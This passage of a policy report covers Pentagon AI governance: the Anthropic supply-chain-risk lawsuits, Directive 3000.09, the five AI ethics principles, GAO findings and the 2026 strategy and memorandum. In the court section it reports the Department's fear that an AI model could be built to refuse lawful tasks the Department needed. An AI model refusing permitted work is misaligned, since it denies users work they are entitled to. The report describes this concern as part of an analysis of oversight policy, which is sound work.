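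Jack Shanahan, by then retired, took Anthropic's side. *Former General sees Pentagon painting ‘bullseye’ on Anthropic* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that he called the company's limits "reasonable" and was more sympathetic to it than he had been to Google in 2018, though he acknowledged that people might expect the opposite from someone who had been "square in the middle" of the Google dispute. *Retired US Air Force General Jack Shanahan on the Anthropic-Pentagon tensions* (Marcus) quotes him as saying that it was "ludicrous" even to suggest putting any current language model in a fully lethal autonomous weapon. Unlike Google, which gave up the contract altogether, Anthropic wanted to keep supplying the military, with two exceptions.

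### In the courts

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March because the Department had designated it a supply chain risk under two separate laws. A government and a company may each refuse the other's terms for a sale, and the lawsuits are about what the government may do to the company afterwards.

The judge in California temporarily blocked the first designation on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. Its own conduct also undermined its case, because on 4 March, the day after Hegseth formally made the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract draft and wrote that "we are very close here". The judge added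 that the Department remained free to choose another supplier.

The appeals court in Washington, D.C., reached the opposite result on the second designation, ruling 2–1 for the Department on 25 September. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks the Department considered necessary and permitted by contract (Huamani 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Anthropic could do that without access to a deployed model, so the California finding that it had no such access does not rule out that risk. A better answer to the concern is that the Department and its cloud providers test every new version of Claude before use. These tests could miss something, but that is true of any company's model.

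For now, the Department is allowed to keep removing Claude from its systems and barring it from defense work. In September, officials expected to finish moving classified work to other models by October (Vincent 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The case was still open in mid-November. Morse (2026) expects the court to agree to a rehearing because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

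## The promise to lead in military ethics and AI safety

In its 2018 AI strategy, the Department promised to hold itself to high standards and made "leading in military ethics and AI safety" the last of five lines of approach. The limits in the later Anthropic dispute came from a supplier instead.

### The seven commitments

In the summary, the Department of Defense promised to do the following:

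- write principles for the ethical and safe use of AI in defense, after consulting experts from universities, companies and other countries;
- fund research into AI that is "resilient, robust, reliable, and secure";
- keep funding "explainable AI", so that users can understand the basis of a system's output;
- pioneer new methods of test and evaluation, and share them;
- discuss its research on ethics and safety openly, including with other countries, to lower the risk of misperception and accidents;
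- argue for a global set of guidelines on military AI;
- look for ways to reduce civilian casualties with AI.

The Department mostly used "safety" to mean that a system should behave as its users expect, even under attack. It wanted AI that was less prone to accidents, unexpected behavior, and bias, and more resistant to hacking and "spoofing", which means deceiving a system with false inputs. It also promised to consider "emergent effects", which arise when systems interact. For example, one program might reroute supply trucks around reported threats while another treats unusual truck movements as a sign of a threat. Each might work as designed, yet together they could send the trucks further and further off course.

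In the summary, the Department said it was committed to "both near- and long-term AI safety", but it did not mention long-term safety again or name any long-term risks or research on them. AI researchers at the time usually used the phrase "long-term AI safety" to mean keeping control of systems far more capable than any that existed. The hazards the Department listed were already familiar in the systems of 2018, although research on unexpected behavior and emergent effects might also help with later systems.

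The Department was already working on some of this through DARPA, its agency for high-risk research, which was funding work on AI that could explain its decisions. But the RAND team found in 2019 that existing testing methods were nowhere near able to ensure that AI was safe. The promise about civilian casualties is the hardest to check. Better information can make each strike less dangerous to civilians, but it can also help commanders find more targets and strike more often. The Department set no measure that would show which effect was larger.

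### Directive 3000.09

The Department already had one binding rule, Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapons. Ash Carter, who later set up the Defense Innovation Board, issued it in November 2012 when he was deputy secretary, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The Federation of American Scientists' *Weapons autonomy* reproduces the definition of an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human ..." A semi-autonomous weapon, such as a homing missile, engages only targets that a person has chosen.

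The directive was meant to make "unintended engagements" rarer and less harmful. The possible causes it listed include human error, coding mistakes, lost communications and enemy hacking. As it stood in 2018, it had four main requirements:

1. Designers had to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".
2. The Department had to test weapons rigorously, in realistic conditions and against enemies who adapt.
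3. Operators needed training and a clear interface.
4. Senior officials had to approve most new kinds of autonomous weapon twice, before development and again before use in the field.

The Department deliberately chose the flexible word "appropriate." A gun that defends a ship against incoming missiles has seconds to fire, so people exercise their judgment in deciding when to switch it on and what it may shoot at. A drone that searches a town for a particular truck leaves more time for a decision, and a mistake could kill bystanders, so a commander would presumably need to stay more closely involved. This flexibility makes one rule workable for very different weapons, but it also makes it hard for an outsider to say that any given weapon breaks the rule.

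The Department reissued the directive in January 2023. Michael Horowitz, the official in charge of the policy, called the changes "relatively minor clarifications and refinements" and said the directive was reissued then because directives must be renewed or canceled every ten years, Breaking Defense reported. He also said that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" and doesn't cover early scientific research. The new version tied AI in weapons to the ethical principles the Department adopted in 2020 and created a working group to help with the senior reviews. The public can't judge how strict those reviews are, because the Department refuses to discuss reviews of particular weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023).

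A larger revision may follow. On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered an update within 90 days (by 3 September) and a review every year after that (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026).

Much of the debate about the update has been over what the directive should cover. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the software that combines sensor data, picks targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon system, whatever drone or missile delivers the force. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) favors updating the existing definitions instead. CSIS has identified a real gap. If a program recommends a hundred targets an hour and an officer approves each in a few seconds, the weapon is not autonomous under the directive, but the officer may be adding very little judgment. However, a broader definition would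 be hard to limit, because much ordinary intelligence software contributes to the choice of targets, and senior officials could not review all of it.

### The five principles

Most military AI is not a weapon, so the Department needed broader principles as well. It gave the drafting to the Defense Innovation Board, the advisers who had proposed a central AI organization in 2016. The board spent about 15 months holding public listening sessions and consulting more than 100 experts, and approved its proposal on 31 October 2019. Defense Secretary Mark Esper adopted the principles in February 2020 with modest changes. For example, the board had asked the Department to "avoid" unintended bias, but Esper asked it to "minimize" such bias. The new wording is more realistic, since no one can remove all bias from a system, but it is also easier to satisfy.

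The principles apply to AI of every kind, in combat or in the office. Here is roughly what each would ask of a tool like Project Maven's, which flags vehicles in drone video for an analyst:

| Principle | General demand | For the vehicle tool |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible | People use judgment and care, and remain answerable for the AI | An analyst checks each alert, and a named officer answers for how the unit uses the tool |
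| Equitable | The Department takes deliberate steps to minimize unintended bias | Developers check whether the tool mistakes civilian trucks for military ones more often in some regions than in others |
| Traceable | Staff understand the technology, and can audit its data, methods and documentation | The team records which footage it used for training and who labeled it, and tells analysts when the tool tends to fail |
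| Reliable | The AI has well-defined uses, and the Department tests it for them throughout its life | If the team tested the tool on desert video in daylight, nobody relies on it over a snowy forest until the team has tested it there |
| Governable | People can detect unintended behavior and switch the system off | If alerts triple after a camera upgrade, the unit can shut the tool down and go back to watching the video |

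Esper assigned the Joint AI Center to coordinate this work. In 2020 the Center ran a pilot course to teach staff from different specialties to apply the principles at each stage of a project. In May 2021 the deputy secretary, Kathleen Hicks, reaffirmed the principles and set six priorities for putting them into practice: governance, troops' trust in AI, how the Department develops and buys AI, requirements for new systems, outside partnerships, and the workforce. The approach became known as "Responsible AI".

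The principles also gave the Department an example to show other countries. NATO adopted a similar list in October 2021. In February 2023 the State Department launched a political declaration on military AI, which more than 50 countries endorsed. They agreed to test their systems and to be able to switch them off. The declaration is the closest the United States came to the global guidelines it had promised, but it isn't legally binding, and China and Russia didn't endorse it.

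### Too general to bind anyone?

One objection to the five principles is that almost any project could claim to follow them. Suppose drones film 10,000 vehicles, 100 of them military. A tool that catches 95 percent of the military vehicles and wrongly flags 2 percent of the rest will produce 95 correct alerts and 198 false ones. An analyst who checks every alert might still find the tool useful, but a commander who treated each alert as an identification would be wrong about two times out of three. The principles require testing and judgment in both cases, but they don't set an acceptable error rate, specify who must refuse an unsafe system, or include a penalty for ignoring them.

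The Department replies that principles are only a starting point. In June 2022 it issued the *Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway*, which turned them into 64 "lines of effort". According to GAO, these were meant to produce the tools, processes and resources needed to apply the principles at each stage of a system's life. The plan assigned each effort to an office. The CDAO, which had just absorbed the Center, would write guidance and policy, while the components would do most of the work and find the staff for it. One of the first efforts they completed was naming an official in each component to lead on Responsible AI.

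This is a good reply in principle, because an auditor can check whether an office has finished a task. GAO did so in a report published on 14 October 2026. Oliverio (2026) reports in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* that, by the CDAO's own records, 29 of the 64 efforts were still incomplete in April 2026, almost four years after the plan came out. The Department had therefore finished 35, a little over half, which is more than critics of the principles might have expected. But the count gives every effort equal weight, so it doesn't show whether the unfinished ones are minor paperwork or the most important safeguards.

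The findings on staff are more worrying. A 2023 memo had authorized ten Responsible AI positions at the CDAO, including an ethicist. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) reports that the office had filled three by February 2026, and that officials thought they were unlikely to fill the rest during the current reorganization. By then the components had reported 378 uses of AI, and officials thought the true number was higher. Three people would struggle even to keep the guidance up to date, though they were never supposed to supervise all of these uses themselves.

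The Responsible AI Working Council, meant to help components solve shared problems, did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. CDAO officials attributed the gap to other priorities, including guidance on generative AI. During the gap, officials from four components ran into problems they thought the council could have helped with. The Air Force, for example, had trouble learning how other components handled oversight while it was setting up its own. The council now meets again, but without a charter that sets its duties or how often it must meet, so GAO warned that it could lapse again.

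GAO also asked ten components about one AI project each, in a survey that ran from June to August 2025. The results are in EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026):

- Nine had set up an oversight body in their guidance, or begun to.
- Seven said that someone would monitor the system's output continuously, and three didn't know.
- Six had identified operational risks, and four had not.
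- Four said that none of the project's requirements matched the six Responsible AI priorities.

The sample is too small to represent the whole Department, but the pattern is what one would expect if the plan had produced committees faster than it changed projects. In written answers, a Marine Corps respondent said that the Responsible AI tools were not available on classified systems, where much of the riskiest work presumably takes place, and an Air Force respondent complained that companies disclosed too little about the data and algorithms behind their proprietary models. DARPA's research on explainable AI is of limited help if the Department buys models it can't inspect.

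The Defense Department turned its AI ethics principles into tasks, and its offices completed many of them, but the rest depend on staff and meetings that the Department has not reliably provided. The Department agreed with GAO's two recommendations, to give the council a charter and to address the staff shortage. GAO also suggested that Congress consider ordering the Department to carry out earlier recommendations on the AI workforce and on cooperation between components.

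### The January 2026 strategy

By the time GAO reported, the Department's leaders had changed their priorities. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth had issued the six-page Department of War strategy, which required "any lawful use" contracts. He credited President Trump's first term, when the Department adopted the 2018 strategy, with establishing the military's lead in AI. Both strategies express fear of rivals, faith in experiments by users and a wish to borrow from private companies. They differ most on speed, testing and the meaning of responsible AI.

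The 2018 strategy also emphasized speed. The Department wanted its staff to learn "by failing quickly, early, and on a small scale", but it meant to adopt AI "rapidly, iteratively, and responsibly". Hegseth wrote that "speed wins" and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He wants the newest commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release. He ordered measures of how fast the main projects deploy AI, how much people use it and how it affects their missions, but none specifically for errors or accidents.

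In AI research, alignment means getting a system to pursue the goals its designers intend. If Hegseth used the word in that sense, he was accepting that some systems will behave in ways nobody wanted. He didn't define it, and he may have meant only that offices shouldn't wait until they all agree. The first reading seems more likely in a document about AI models.

In 2018, the Department promised to pioneer new testing methods. Hegseth later listed "test and evaluation and certification" among the areas in which the Department must remove "blockers". This could mean removing whatever delays tests, which would be welcome, or treating the tests themselves as the delay. His sentence ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", which makes the second reading more likely. He also created a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive any requirement not set by law.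 The five principles and most of the 2022 plan are Department policy, so the board could presumably waive much of what they require.

Under the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", Hegseth redefined responsible AI as models without "ideological 'tuning'" that distorts their answers and without suppliers' limits on lawful military use. He asked for benchmarks of objectivity within 90 days. Accurate answers matter to a military user, and a test for them would fit the principle of reliability. But Hegseth didn't mention the five principles, Directive 3000.09 or civilian casualties. He didn't repeal the principles, although he told the CDAO to bring all existing AI guidance into line with his memo.

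He reasons that military AI will be a race "for the foreseeable future". Commercial models improve so quickly that a force using last year's models could fall behind an enemy with this year's, and troops could die because a useful tool was still waiting for approval. He also expects to learn more by giving operators AI and collecting their feedback within days than by planning at length. This is a strong argument for a chatbot that drafts reports, because its mistakes usually do little harm and someone can correct them.

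It is much weaker for weapons and targeting, where one mistake can kill people and no later update can undo it. Hegseth applied the same rule to both. One of his seven leading projects is to build AI agents for work ranging from campaign planning to "kill chain execution" (the steps from finding a target to striking it). The 30-day goal also makes testing harder, because a new model can fail in different ways from the one it replaces. Good results for the old model are therefore only a rough guide to how the new one will perform.

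Critics also argue that safety and speed are compatible. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Oliverio that responsible AI "should be considered the same as operationally effective AI", because testing shows operators what a system can and can't do. The Department made the same argument in its 2022 plan, saying it expected troops to adopt AI faster if they trusted it. Jack Shanahan, the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center's first director, warned in June of catastrophe from moving fast without proper testing, according to PureSource News. The critics can't show that every month of testing is worth the delay, and Hegseth is right that delay does harm. But he offered no evidence that it does more harm than inadequate testing across the board, and the balance surely differs from one system to another.

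Shanahan was commenting on President Trump's June memorandum, which is more careful than Hegseth's strategy. It also called for faster adoption, but it ordered that AI for national security be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". It defined steerability as the ability to shape a system's internal behavior so that it pursues given objectives, which is close to what researchers call alignment. Trump asked for research on all four qualities, a test range for AI, and standard testing methods within 120 days. Rocco reports in *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps* that Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, welcomed the plans for testing and for updating the weapons directive. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) also describes a more cautious stance.

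The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, took the opposite view in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), dismissing the promises about constitutional rights as "lip service". EPIC has a point about guardrails, since the president also rescinded President Biden's 2024 memorandum, whose accompanying framework had banned certain uses of AI. But the new memorandum makes a real commitment to testing, with deadlines that the 2018 strategy lacked. It doesn't mention the Barrier Removal Board, which presumably can't waive a president's order but could still waive the Department's own rules on testing.
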